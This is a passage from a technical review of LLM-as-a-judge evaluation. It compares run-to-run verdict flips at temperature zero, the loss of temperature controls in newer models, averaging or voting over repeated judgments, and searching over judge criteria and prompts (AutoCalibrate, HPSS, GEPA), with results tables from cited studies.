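Ayyagari measured how much this matters for leaderboards. Ten models answered the questions of three benchmarks once, and four judges evaluated those answers ten times at temperature zero, with the model version fixed. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge compared each answer with a fixed reference model's answer. On MT-Bench, it scored answers separately, and Ayyagari checked which of two models scored higher. The flip rate is the chance that two of the ten runs disagree.

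| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench (first turn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 14.71% |

Most comparisons never flipped. Gemini, the main judge, changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time. That second figure sounds alarming but says little about Gemini in particular. If $a$ of ten runs favour one verdict and the rest another, the share of disagreeing pairs of runs is

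$$\frac{a(10-a)}{45},$$

which is 20% for a 9–1 split and 56% for a 5–5 split. If every split from 1–9 to 9–1 were equally common, the average would be 41%. All four judges fell between 34% and 40% on the two benchmarks with direct comparisons. They differed in how often they wavered, by a factor of about 40, and hardly at all in how evenly they split when they did.

The rankings mostly stayed the same from run to run. No judge changed its top model, or moved a model from beating the reference to losing to it. With Gemini as judge, the sets of the top three and top five models were the same in all ten runs. Further down, Gemini reversed the order of Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B in four of the ten runs on AlpacaEval 2, where their win rates were 39.6% and 39.3%. The other judges were less stable. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5 changed its top three in at least half of all pairs of runs. Even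 Haiku changed its top five in at least 36% of pairs, because two models were almost exactly tied for fifth place.

A perfectly repeatable judge would hardly have made the leaderboard more precise. Ayyagari estimated how the ranking would change with a different sample of questions. On Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models were too close to separate with 95% confidence, and removing all variation between the judge's runs left that number at six. The noise that remains at temperature zero is therefore a weak argument against fixed settings when there are hundreds of questions, though a stronger one when someone reads individual verdicts.

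The true flip rates may be higher, because Ayyagari didn't prevent the cloud platform from reusing stored replies. Reuse would make a judge seem more consistent than it is, and may explain part of Haiku's low rate.

### Fifty trials per question

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used fewer questions and far more repeats. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compared two good answers to each of 29 questions 50 times at temperature 1. The flip rate, the share of trials that went against the majority verdict, averaged 13.6%. But each judge gave the same verdict every time on about a third of the questions and had a flip rate above 20% on 28% of them.

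Yagubyan and Ayyagari define flip rate differently. An 8–2 split gives a flip rate of 20% by Yagubyan's definition and 36% by Ayyagari's, so the gap between the two studies is larger than it looks. Some of the gap comes from the temperature, and some from Yagubyan's choice of answers that were close in quality.

In ten further trials per question, setting the temperature to zero reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. The verdicts on one question still split 50–50. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers. Position bias may also contribute, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials. A judge that always preferred whichever answer came first would change its verdict about half the time, even with no noise.

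### Pass/fail judges in safety evaluations

A safety evaluation may depend on a few verdicts, whereas a leaderboard averages over hundreds. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined aisev, an open-source evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute that uses a judge to mark each response as a pass or a fail. The tool's code didn't set a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. On items near the pass/fail boundary, up to about half of 20 identical runs gave a different verdict from the rest.

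Setting the temperature to zero reduced the variation between runs but did not eliminate it. Of seven borderline items, one or two still changed between runs, even when Tamba also restricted the model to its single most probable token at each step. The items were deliberately borderline, so this isn't the failure rate of a whole evaluation, but such items determine whether a model narrowly passes or fails.

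Leaving the temperature unset is an easy mistake. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the main judge ran at temperature zero, but the second judge, used to check it, ran at the default of 1.0. The study also shows that results can vary even with a perfectly consistent judge, because the responses being judged vary. The models under test switched between refusing and answering a harmful request, with a flip rate of 7.8% at temperature zero and 19.4% at 1.0.

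### Models that no longer accept a temperature

Several leading models no longer allow a temperature of zero. For Claude Fable 5, AWS requires the temperature to be 1.0 or left unset, and lists no support for restricting the model to its most probable tokens. Users also can't switch off the reasoning that precedes the model's answer. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 have also dropped the temperature setting.

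OpenAI's reasoning models behave similarly. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that has a model check a chatbot's inputs and outputs, requested a temperature of 0.001 to make these checks repeatable, but OpenAI's o1, o3 and most GPT-5 models returned an error (Pouyanpi, 2025, *fix(llm): filter temperature parameter for OpenAI reasoning models*). The fix was to stop sending the setting, which leaves the checks running at a temperature of 1. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reports that losing the temperature setting broke their code and that they went back to GPT-4.1.

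According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the temperature setting. An old script that sets it to zero will run normally, and with no error to alert them, its users may keep describing the judge as deterministic.

Open models that users run themselves still allow any temperature, and so do some older commercial ones. But providers retire models, which weakens the argument that others can rerun a judge built on an older one. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro but had to give up when the older one disappeared from the platform during the study.

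### When a fixed error cancels

With an open model, deterministic software and a temperature of zero, every score repeats exactly but still depends on the one set of examples in the prompt. In the earlier three-score example, changing that set moved the temperature-zero score from 7 to 8, a difference that rerunning the original prompt would never have revealed.

Defenders of fixed settings can reasonably reply that most users only want to know which text is better, and a bias that affects every text equally doesn't change the ranking. Random example sets could even make the ranking less accurate, because one text might be scored with examples that raise scores and its rival with examples that lower them.

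To see when this works, split the effect of example set $D$ on text $a$ into a shift $c_D$ that all texts share and a remainder $g_D(a)$ that is particular to the text. Without sampling noise, the score is

$$Y_a = \mu_a + c_D + g_D(a),$$

where $\mu_a$ is the text's average score over all example sets. The difference between two texts is then

$$Y_a - Y_b = (\mu_a - \mu_b) + \big(g_D(a) - g_D(b)\big).$$

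Scoring every essay with the same example set cancels the shift that the set adds to all scores, but not the part that differs between essays. Suppose two essays average 7.0 and 6.6 over all example sets. A set that adds 0.5 to both keeps them in order. A set of long, elaborate examples might add 0.1 to the first essay and 0.7 to the second, which is also long and elaborate. The judge then scores them 7.1 and 7.3, and because the settings are fixed, it reverses their order on every run.

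Nobody has measured $g_D$ for example sets on a current judge, but other fixed choices have effects that don't cancel. Yagubyan reworded the judge's prompt without changing its meaning and repeated ten of the comparisons 20 times with each version. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. A shift shared by both answers couldn't have changed the verdict, although sampling noise could have on the closest questions.

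Changing the judge model has a larger effect. In Ayyagari's study, two runs of the same judge produced Arena-Hard rankings with an average Kendall correlation of at least 0.90. The correlations between Gemini and the two Sonnet judges were 0.64 and 0.42, so they put 18% and 29% of model pairs, respectively, in opposite orders. Gemini was the only judge to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B. It may favor its own answers, or it may score answers cut off at a length limit differently from the other judges. Either way, at least one judge is making an error that repeats on every run and changes the ranking.

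Even a shared shift can matter when scores are whole numbers. If two texts would score 7.4 and 7.6 on a finer scale, a judge that rounds gives them a 7 and an 8. If both scores shift up by 0.3, each text gets an 8. This happens a lot near the top of the scale. Gemini's average score on MT-Bench was 9.58 out of 10, which leaves little room to separate good answers.

The reply also fails whenever the absolute score matters, as it does with a pass mark or when someone compares scores from two studies that used different prompts or judges. On the same MT-Bench answers, Sonnet 4.6's scores averaged 7.64, almost two points below Gemini's. Comparing only differences is not safe either. Schreiber and Goldstein had a second judge, GPT-4.1 mini, score their 100 completions with the same prompt. Both judges scored the same group of completions higher, but the average gap between the two groups was 1.04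 points with Haiku and 0.54 with GPT-4.1 mini.

To find out how large $g_D(a)$ is, the user has to score at least some of the texts with a second example set and see whether the order changes.

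## The case for averaging repeated judgments

The alternative to setting the temperature to zero is to keep it above zero, run the judge on the same text several times and average the scores. Supporters of averaging argue that the mean of the judge's score distribution carries more information about the text than one random draw from it. They also prefer the mean to the most probable score, which is roughly what a judge returns at temperature zero.

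Take the judge from the earlier example, which gives a text a 6, 7 or 8 with probabilities of 0.19, 0.51 and 0.31. Suppose that for a slightly worse text the probabilities are 0.31, 0.51 and 0.19. The means are 7.12 and 6.88, but at temperature zero both texts get a 7. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the general argument: the most probable score can be the same for two quite different distributions, and the mean can often separate them. At temperature 1, the chance of ranking the two texts correctly depends on the number of calls:

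| Calls per text | Better text scores higher | Tie | Worse text scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 37% | 22% |
| 8 | 70% | 11% | 19% |
| 64 | 97% | 1% | 2% |

Going from one call to eight mostly turns ties into correct rankings. The share of wrong rankings hardly changes until the number of calls is much larger.

When the user makes $k$ calls with one prompt, the sampling variance of the mean falls as $1/k$ under the two-source formula, but the effect of the example set remains. The sampling standard deviation falls as $1/\sqrt{k}$, so halving it takes four times as many calls. Averaging also makes the scale finer. One call on a scale of 1 to 10 can return ten values, while the mean of $k$ calls can take $9k+1$ values, or 73 for eight calls.

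Some researchers average far more than eight judgments. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) averaged 64 calls for each solution to a research-level maths problem. With most of the sampling noise gone, the rankings from three different prompt templates had correlations above 0.9. But averaging only helps when a judge's scores vary. Two Qwen3 judges in the same study gave most solutions scores near 10, so the averages for those solutions were also near 10.

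### G-Eval and the mean score

The best-known early use of averaging is G-Eval. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate news summaries and chatbot replies, following evaluation steps that a model had written from the scoring criteria. They noticed that one score, such as 3 on a five-point scale, often dominated. The models also gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many texts tied. Their solution was to weight each possible score $s_i$ by its probability:

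$$\text{score} = \sum_{i} p(s_i)\, s_i.$$

GPT-3.5's token probabilities were available, so one call was enough to get the probability of each score. GPT-4's were not, so the researchers sampled 20 scores at temperature 1 and used each score's frequency to estimate its probability. Weighting the scores by these frequencies is the same as averaging the 20 samples.

Weighting helped GPT-4 only slightly. On SummEval, a collection of summaries rated by people, it raised GPT-4's average Spearman correlation with the human ratings from 0.502 to 0.514, compared with a rise from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's Kendall correlation fell from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties, which count as neither agreement nor disagreement. A judge that gives two similar texts the same score avoids the risk of ranking them wrongly, which can inflate its Kendall correlation.

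Later work gives the mean broader support. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the mean score did better than the most probable score in every setting they tested. *JudgeMoE* also reports that scores computed from the whole distribution usually do better than the most probable score. It combines the distributions of several judges, weighting them according to the text. Across 16 pairings of judges and datasets, this raised the Spearman correlation by an average of 0.039 over the best single judge, though four pairings showed no gain.

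A judge's distribution of scores describes the model's own uncertainty, which may not match how much people disagree about a text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, train the judge to match its distribution to that of human ratings.

### Sampling scores or reading the probabilities

If the software reports token probabilities, a user can compute the mean from one call instead of estimating it from many. For a judge that answers yes or no, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "yes" and divides by the total for "yes" and "no". This gives a score between 0 and 1, whereas a sampled verdict is only yes or no, so ranking answers by one verdict each produces many ties.

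*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (Thelwall and Yang, 2025) compared the usual method of averaging repeated scores with weighting scores by token probability. GPT-4o mini rated the quality of 96,800 journal articles from the UK's 2021 national research assessment from one to four stars, based on their titles and abstracts. The assessors had destroyed the scores of individual articles, so Thelwall and Yang used the submitting department's average score as a stand-in. Weighting by token probability gave a slightly higher correlation with these department averages. It worked best in 24 of 34 fields, which contained 98% of the articles.

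Thelwall and Yang also tried asking the model to state the probabilities itself, which worked much worse. In the health and life sciences, more than half of the replies gave probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% for one, two, three and four stars. When the model scored the articles that had received those percentages, it gave more than 90% of them three stars.

Even the token probabilities varied between identical calls. For one article, the probability of three stars was 82% on some calls and 92% on others, so the weighted score moved between 3.08 and 3.18. Thelwall and Yang therefore recommend making five calls and averaging the weighted scores.

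Access to token probabilities can be limited. In April 2025, OpenAI's interface gave Thelwall and Yang the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens at each step, and Google's Gemini gave none. A deeper problem is that these probabilities can mislead when a judge reasons before scoring. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, note that once the reasoning is written, nearly all the probability falls on one verdict. The judge then looks almost certain, even though another run might reach a different verdict through different reasoning. Sampling complete judgments captures this variation, which the final token's probabilities miss.

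Thelwall and Yang avoided the problem by asking for the score immediately. When they ignored the probabilities and used only the score that the model returned, this short prompt did worse than the standard one, which often produced a discussion of the article before the score. Weighting the scores by their probabilities more than made up for the difference.

### One judgment against eight

The most detailed test of averaging is Lail and Markham's study of April 2026. It used RewardBench 2, in which each item has a question and four answers, only one of them correct, so a judge that guesses at random scores about 25%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, used programs to check whether answers followed precise instructions and two language models to check whether they were factually accurate, so "correct" doesn't always mean that people preferred the answer.

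Lail and Markham used 1,753 items, leaving out a section on questions with several right answers. The judge scored each of the four answers separately from 1 to 10, at temperature 1 and with the models' built-in reasoning switched off. It got an item right only if the correct answer had the highest mean score and no other answer matched it. These are the accuracies of three OpenAI models, in per cent:

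| Judgments per answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7 | 77.3 | 78.4 | 80.1 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8 | 73.0 | 74.8 | 77.1 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3 | 60.8 | 65.4 | 69.6 | 71.4 |

The overall gains are 9.8, 14.4 and 19.1 points, with larger gains for smaller models. The 95% margins of error are about two points, so these gains are far too large to be due to chance. Three judgments per answer give a little over two thirds of the gain for all three models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 72.3% to 82.7%, about as much as GPT-5.4.

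Eight judgments cost only five times as much as one because Lail and Markham requested all eight replies together and so paid for the prompt once. At the same prices, three judgments would cost about 2.1 times as much as one. Repeated judgments from a small model may be better value than a single judgment from a large one. GPT-5.4 mini with eight judgments cost 1.2 times as much as GPT-5.4 with one and scored 7.5 points higher. Nano with eight almost matched the single GPT-5.4 judgment at 0.4 times the cost. The savings from paying for the prompt once would shrink for judges that reason at length, because the user pays for every reply and longer replies make up more of the bill.

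Adding one sentence of scoring criteria for each category of question also helped, and cost almost nothing. The sentence for maths was an instruction to check whether the steps were valid and the final answer correct. GPT-5.4 rose from 71.7% to 74.7% with one judgment, and from 81.5% to 83.6% with eight. The best result in the study, 85.8%, came from Claude Haiku 4.5 with eight judgments and these criteria. The paper describes this as a gain of 13.5 points over a single judgment by Sonnet without the criteria, so the gain combines the effects of changing the model, adding the criteria and using more judgments.

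GPT-5.4's accuracy with one judgment stayed between 71% and 73% at every temperature from 0 to 1, so raising the temperature did not measurably hurt single judgments. It also made repetition more useful. Using eight judgments instead of one raised accuracy by 9.8 points at temperature 1, compared with 4.6 points at temperature 0 (from 72.5% to 77.1%). Repetition helped even at temperature 0 because the judge was not perfectly deterministic.

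These results come from one benchmark, with short texts and one round of data collection. Lail and Markham also suggest that reasoning may itself reduce noise, leaving less for averaging to remove. That matters for judges such as Claude Fable 5, because users cannot switch off its reasoning.

### How much of the gain is tie-breaking

Lail and Markham counted every tie as an error. With one judgment per answer, GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4% of items, and with eight on 4.5%. If a tie means that two or more answers shared the top score, the results divide up like this:

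| Outcome | One judgment | Eight judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer alone at the top | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Tie at the top | 20.4% | 4.5% |
| Wrong answer alone at the top | 7.9% | 14.0% |

Averaging made the judge choose wrong answers more often, because it resolved some ties in favor of the wrong answer. Ties fell by 15.9 points, while correct choices rose by 9.8 points and wrong choices by 6.1.

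A fairer comparison would break the remaining ties at random, but Lail and Markham did not report one. If every tie was between the correct answer and one other, random tie-breaking would give the single judgment 81.9%, slightly more than eight judgments scored without it. Eight judgments would reach 83.8% with it, and the gain from averaging would shrink from 9.8 points to 1.9. If all four answers were tied each time, the scores would be 76.8% and 82.6%, a gain of 5.8 points. The gain would be larger still if some ties left out the correct answer.

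The size of the noise also suggests that ties matter a great deal. The standard deviation of a response's eight scores averaged only 0.3 points on a scale with one-point steps, so much of the benefit of averaging probably comes from recovering differences smaller than a point. That could also explain the gain at temperature zero, because a single 8 among seven 7s is enough to break a tie.

Breaking ties is more useful when someone has to choose one of four answers than when the judge checks each answer against a pass mark. A user who only wants to break ties could save money by repeating judgments only on the items that tie.

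### Averaging verdicts

Repeated judgments can also help where ties are impossible. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, asked three open models whether summaries were consistent with the articles they summarised. Each model answered yes or no in three separate runs, so there was always a majority. This table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries:

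| Judge | Single run (average) | Majority of three | Sampling switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Majority voting scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher than a single run, and none of the gain came from tie-breaking. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling hurts performance, but doing so lowered the score by at most 0.7 points compared with a single sampled run, which is within the usual variation between runs. The stronger argument for keeping sampling on is that majority voting depends on it.

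A majority vote over sampled judgments can beat a single judgment made without sampling. Without sampling, the judge follows only one line of reasoning, which may lead to a different verdict from the one most lines would reach.

A majority vote discards information of its own, because a 5–4 result counts the same as 9–0. Dadkhahi and colleagues used the counts instead. For $c_+$ votes in favour of one answer and $c_-$ in favour of the other, they measured the margin as

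$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{c_+ + 1}{c_- + 1},$$

which is 0.09 for 5–4 and 1.15 for 9–0. A similar measure captures how often the judge called a tie. They then used a labelled set to fit a model that turns the two measures into probabilities for a win, a loss and a tie, and chose the verdict with the smallest expected error. A win mistaken for a loss counted as two errors, and a mistake involving a tie as one.

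With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, going from 4 to 12 votes reduced this method's error on all six sections of RewardBench 2 but increased the error of a simple majority vote on all six. On factual questions, this method's error fell from 0.487 to 0.451, while the majority vote's rose from 0.615 to 0.647. More votes make the majority settle on the judge's most common verdict, which doesn't help if that verdict is often wrong. Changing the prompt slightly moved Gemini's share of tie votes from 12.4% to 37.6%, so its threshold for calling a tie is hardly fixed. Some of this method's advantage must come from its labelled set, which the majority vote didn't use.

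### Adding a scored example

Lail and Markham also tested whether one scored example in the prompt would steady the judge. For each question they picked another question at random, usually from the same category, and had GPT-5.4 score one of its answers once. They then put that answer and its score in the prompt for all four answers to the original question. GPT-5.4's accuracy was:

| Example in the prompt | One judgment | Eight judgments |
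|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| A correct answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| An incorrect answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| An answer from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

An example added about one or two points with a single judgment but almost nothing with eight. Lail and Markham conclude that averaging had already removed most of the noise that an example would reduce. An example from another category worked as well as a correct answer from the same category, so the examples probably helped by showing the judge how to use the scale. Combining an incorrect example with the written criteria gave slightly worse results than the criteria alone: 82.6% against 83.6% for GPT-5.4, and 79.2% against 81.5% for the mini model.

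This experiment doesn't measure how much the choice of example matters. Each question had its own random example, so the effects of helpful and unhelpful examples largely cancelled out in the overall accuracy. But all eight judgments of an answer shared the same example, so averaging them could not remove its effect on that answer's score. To reduce that effect, the user would have to draw a new example for each judgment.

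### Blending two models

Lail and Markham's last idea was to mix the average scores of GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4, giving the larger model more weight on answers where the small one wavered. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the small model's eight scores for answer $i$, the blended score is

$$(1-w_i)\,\bar{s}_i^{\,\text{mini}} + w_i\,\bar{s}_i^{\,\text{full}}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\sigma_i - m)}}.$$

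The midpoint $m$ sets how much the small model's scores must vary before the larger model's score dominates the blend. The researchers tried every value of $\sigma_i$ in the data as a midpoint and kept the most accurate. On the same data, the best blend scored 83.2%, 1.7 points higher than GPT-5.4 alone (81.5%). This gain disappeared when they chose the midpoint on 80% of the items and tested it on the rest, where the blend scored 80.2%.

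Lail and Markham attribute this partly to overfitting. There were so many midpoints to choose from that the winner fit random quirks of the data used to choose it. The held-out set had only about 340 items and a margin of error of 4.2 points, so a small real benefit remains possible. But the blend cost 6.1 times as much as a single GPT-5.4 judgment, which was more than the cost of eight judgments from GPT-5.4 alone.

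## The case for trying many random example sets and keeping the best

Averaging leaves the judge's prompt alone and runs it repeatedly. Another response to varying scores spends the extra calls on the prompt itself. The user generates many versions from random examples, keeps the one that agrees best with human scores, and then judges each new text once at temperature zero. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) set out this approach in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, a September 2023 preprint, and called their method AutoCalibrate. (The lead author is not the Liu who led the work on G-Eval.)

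### Missing criteria as a cause of unstable scores

A typical judge prompt in 2023 named a quality, such as coherence, and a scale, such as 0 to 100, but gave no rules for assigning scores. Liu and colleagues call this "insufficient prompting" and blame it for scores that are inconsistent and out of line with people's. Without rules, a judge has to use its own standard for a 4, and several standards may seem about equally reasonable. In the earlier three-score example, that would give 6, 7 and 8 similar probabilities. Clear criteria should concentrate the probability on one score, so a single call would be enough.

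Good criteria are hard to write by hand because they can require expert knowledge, and the writer's own preferences can influence them. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that poorly written criteria lower a judge's agreement with experts. Human scores are easier to collect, because people can rate a summary without explaining their criteria. AutoCalibrate therefore starts from human scores and has a model infer the criteria from them.

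Inferring criteria from human judgments has since become common. *RubricHub* (2026) lists it as one of three ways to produce criteria automatically, along with asking a model to write them for a task and extracting them from documents such as academic surveys. Other methods also use fixed criteria but do not search for them. The RULERS system in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) converts an existing rubric into a locked specification, requires evidence from the text for each score, and then adjusts the scores to match how people use the scale.

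### The algorithm, step by step

AutoCalibrate needs a labelled set and a measure of human agreement, such as Spearman's correlation. For news summaries, the procedure runs as follows for each quality, such as fluency or relevance:

1. Draw a few summaries at random from the labelled set, with their human scores. The example sets contain 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 summaries.
2. Show them to GPT-4 and ask for the criteria that would best explain the scores. Do this three times at temperature 1.
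3. Repeat with new random examples until there have been four trials at each size.
4. Put each draft into the judge's prompt, score the labelled set with it, and compute the correlation with the human scores.
5. Keep the $K$ drafts with the highest correlations.
6. For each surviving draft, find the summaries on which the judge and people disagreed strongly. Show GPT-4 one, two or four of these at random and ask it to revise the criteria. Run four trials at each size, with two revisions per trial.
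7. Score the revisions on the labelled set too, and return whichever draft or revision has the highest correlation.

The judge then scores each text against the winning criteria in a single call at temperature zero. It gives its score before any explanation, and its reply can be at most 20 tokens long.

The drafting stage produces $5 \times 4 \times 3 = 60$ candidates, and refinement adds $3 \times 4 \times 2 = 24$ for each draft kept. The corresponding settings give 72 drafts for sentences generated from data and 54 for detecting false statements in summaries. The published settings omit $K$, the number of drafts kept. If it were 5, the search on summaries would compare 180 candidates, and scoring 100 labelled summaries with each would take 18,000 calls for a single quality. G-Eval makes 20 calls per text and AutoCalibrate makes one, so if every call costs the same, AutoCalibrate's savings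 would cover the search after about 950 new texts.

AutoCalibrate uses its Monte Carlo trials to search for criteria and never averages their results. Averaging leaves the judge's bias, $\mu - h$, unchanged, but new criteria change what the judge scores highly, and so change $\mu$. A judge that overrates long summaries will overrate them on every call, but adding a sentence about concision to the criteria might correct this.

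Liu and colleagues draw the examples at random because of the label and position biases that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3. If most of the examples have high scores, or the last few do, GPT-4 may write criteria that are too lenient. Other draws will bias the criteria in other ways, and Liu and colleagues then use the human scores to choose between the drafts. *Open Rubric System* (2026) similarly warns that criteria inferred from pairs of preferred and rejected answers can pick up accidental features of those pairs. If the preferred answers happen to be longer, for instance, the model may write a rule that rewards length.

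### The chance of at least one good draw

Suppose a share $q$ of all possible drafts would make a good judge. If the draws are independent, the chance that $n$ of them include at least one good draft is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

With one good draft in five, a single draw succeeds 20% of the time and twelve draws succeed 93% of the time. When good drafts are rarer, more draws are needed:

| Share of drafts that are good | 1 draw | 12 draws | 20 draws | 60 draws |
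|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 93% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 46% | 64% | 95% |
| 1% | 1% | 11% | 18% | 45% |

AutoCalibrate's 60 drafts of criteria for summaries are not fully independent, because three drafts came from each of 20 example sets. They would be equivalent to 20 independent drafts if the examples alone determined a draft's quality, and to 60 if the examples made no difference, so the true figure is probably in between. A user who can generate only a fixed number of drafts would do better to draw new examples for each one.

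Liu and colleagues published two drafts of criteria for judging the relevance of summaries in SummEval, which show how much candidates can differ. The first described a good summary in general terms, and GPT-4's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.56 with human scores. The second set out a separate rule for each score from 1 to 5, and the correlation was 0.52. The correlation was 0.532 without any criteria, so a user who had drawn only the second draft would have gained nothing from it.

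The formula gives the chance that the pool contains a good draft. To find that draft, the user needs enough labelled texts to tell good drafts from those that score well by chance.

### Results with GPT-4

Liu and colleagues tested AutoCalibrate on summaries (NewsRoom and SummEval), on sentences generated from data about restaurants and hotels (SFRES and SFHOT), and on the factual consistency of summaries (QAGS). These are average Spearman correlations with human scores:

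| Data | GPT-4 without criteria | AutoCalibrate without refinement | Full AutoCalibrate | G-Eval with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsRoom | 0.578 | 0.614 | 0.638 | – |
| SummEval | 0.493 | – | 0.529 | 0.514 |
| SFRES and SFHOT | 0.344 | 0.369 | 0.382 | – |
| QAGS | 0.643 | 0.688 | 0.703 | 0.611 |

Where Liu and colleagues measured the two stages separately, drafting and selection accounted for about 60% to 75% of the gain and refinement for the rest. Refinement can't make the result worse on the labelled set, because the surviving drafts remain candidates in the final selection. In one case, GPT-4 added to its fluency criteria that a summary should be in the right format and not, say, a list of bullet points, and the correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.64.

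On SummEval, AutoCalibrate did slightly better than G-Eval while making one call per text instead of 20. It was ahead on fluency and relevance but slightly behind on coherence (0.570 against 0.582) and consistency (0.500 against 0.507). Its lead in Kendall's correlation was larger, at 0.474 against 0.418. However, a single GPT-4 call without any criteria scored 0.443, so nearly half of that lead didn't come from the criteria. That part probably reflects the way ties favour a judge that doesn't average.

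Most details of the criteria made little difference. The number of examples had no significant effect except on one half of QAGS, and 8 to 12 were enough for every task. Most of the criteria were between 60 and 600 words long. Short criteria worked better for judging fluency, and longer ones for factual consistency. General descriptions and score-by-score rules did about equally well overall. Adding evaluation steps in the style of G-Eval left the average correlation on SummEval at 0.523.

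These are results for a 2023 model, and stronger judges, such as those that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested, may have less to gain.

### Gaps in the evidence for AutoCalibrate

The ablations show that GPT-4 judged better with the selected criteria than with none, but not that it took 60 drafts to find them. Liu and colleagues did not vary the number of trials, report how an average draft performed, or compare the winner with criteria written by a person. If the average draft on NewsRoom would have scored 0.61, most of the benefit came from having criteria at all, and one or two drafts would have done nearly as well.

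They also did not measure how much the scores varied. The preprint is motivated by inconsistent scores, but every result is a correlation with human scores, and it includes no test in which the same text is judged repeatedly with and without criteria. The gain in stability is an inference from the fixed criteria and the temperature of zero, and a temperature of zero would have made the old prompt's scores steadier too.

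They also did not rerun the whole procedure. The finished judge has no few-shot examples in its prompt, so its everyday scores don't vary with the choice of example set. But its criteria depend on which examples the search happened to draw. A second search could return different criteria and rank some texts differently, and nobody using the first judge would notice. The preprint contains one hint of such variation. It reports AutoCalibrate's correlation for coherence on SummEval as 0.570 in the main results and 0.550 in the comparison with evaluation steps, and does not explain the difference.

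### Searching over the whole prompt

A later paper, *HPSS* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025), also chose candidates by their agreement with human judgements but searched over more than the criteria. It varied eight parts of a judge's prompt, including the scoring scale, the number of examples, the source of the criteria and the order of the sections, which gave 12,960 possible combinations. The search could test only 71 of them on the labelled set, so it tracked which settings had worked well and tried those more often.

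Half of each dataset was reserved for the final test, which makes the results stronger evidence than AutoCalibrate's. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the average Spearman correlations were:

| Prompt | Calls per text | Summaries (SummEval) | Dialogue (Topical-Chat) | Stories (HANNA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench prompt | 1 | 0.432 | 0.562 | 0.464 |
| G-Eval | 20 | 0.470 | 0.615 | 0.484 |
| Analysis before rating, with examples | 20 | 0.532 | 0.660 | 0.555 |
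| HPSS | 1 | 0.564 | 0.740 | 0.545 |

One call with a well-chosen prompt beat 20 calls with an ordinary one on two of these three tasks and came close on the third. This supports the claim that a better prompt can replace repeated judgments. But Wen and colleagues also found that averaging several judgments improved HPSS further, so a good prompt still leaves some noise that averaging can remove.

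The study also found that undirected search produced about three quarters of HPSS's gain for Qwen2.5 14B. The average correlation over five datasets was 0.387 with the MT-Bench prompt and 0.508 with HPSS. When Wen and colleagues removed the guidance from HPSS, so that the search changed settings at random and kept the best results, the correlation was still 0.478.

Of the four options for the number of examples (0, 3, 5 and 10), ten worked best on average for GPT-4o mini and worst for Qwen2.5 14B, with large differences between tasks. With GPT-4o mini, the search cost about $8 for each quality judged on each dataset. It found prompts that beat human-designed ones, even with only about 100 labelled texts per dataset.

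### Learning from the judge's mistakes

AutoCalibrate generates its first 60 drafts independently, so a bad draft does not help improve the others. GEPA, now a popular prompt optimiser, creates each candidate by having a model read records of the judge's mistakes and rewrite an earlier prompt to address them. It keeps several prompts that do well on different items, so a prompt with a useful rule for rare cases can remain even if its average score is mediocre.

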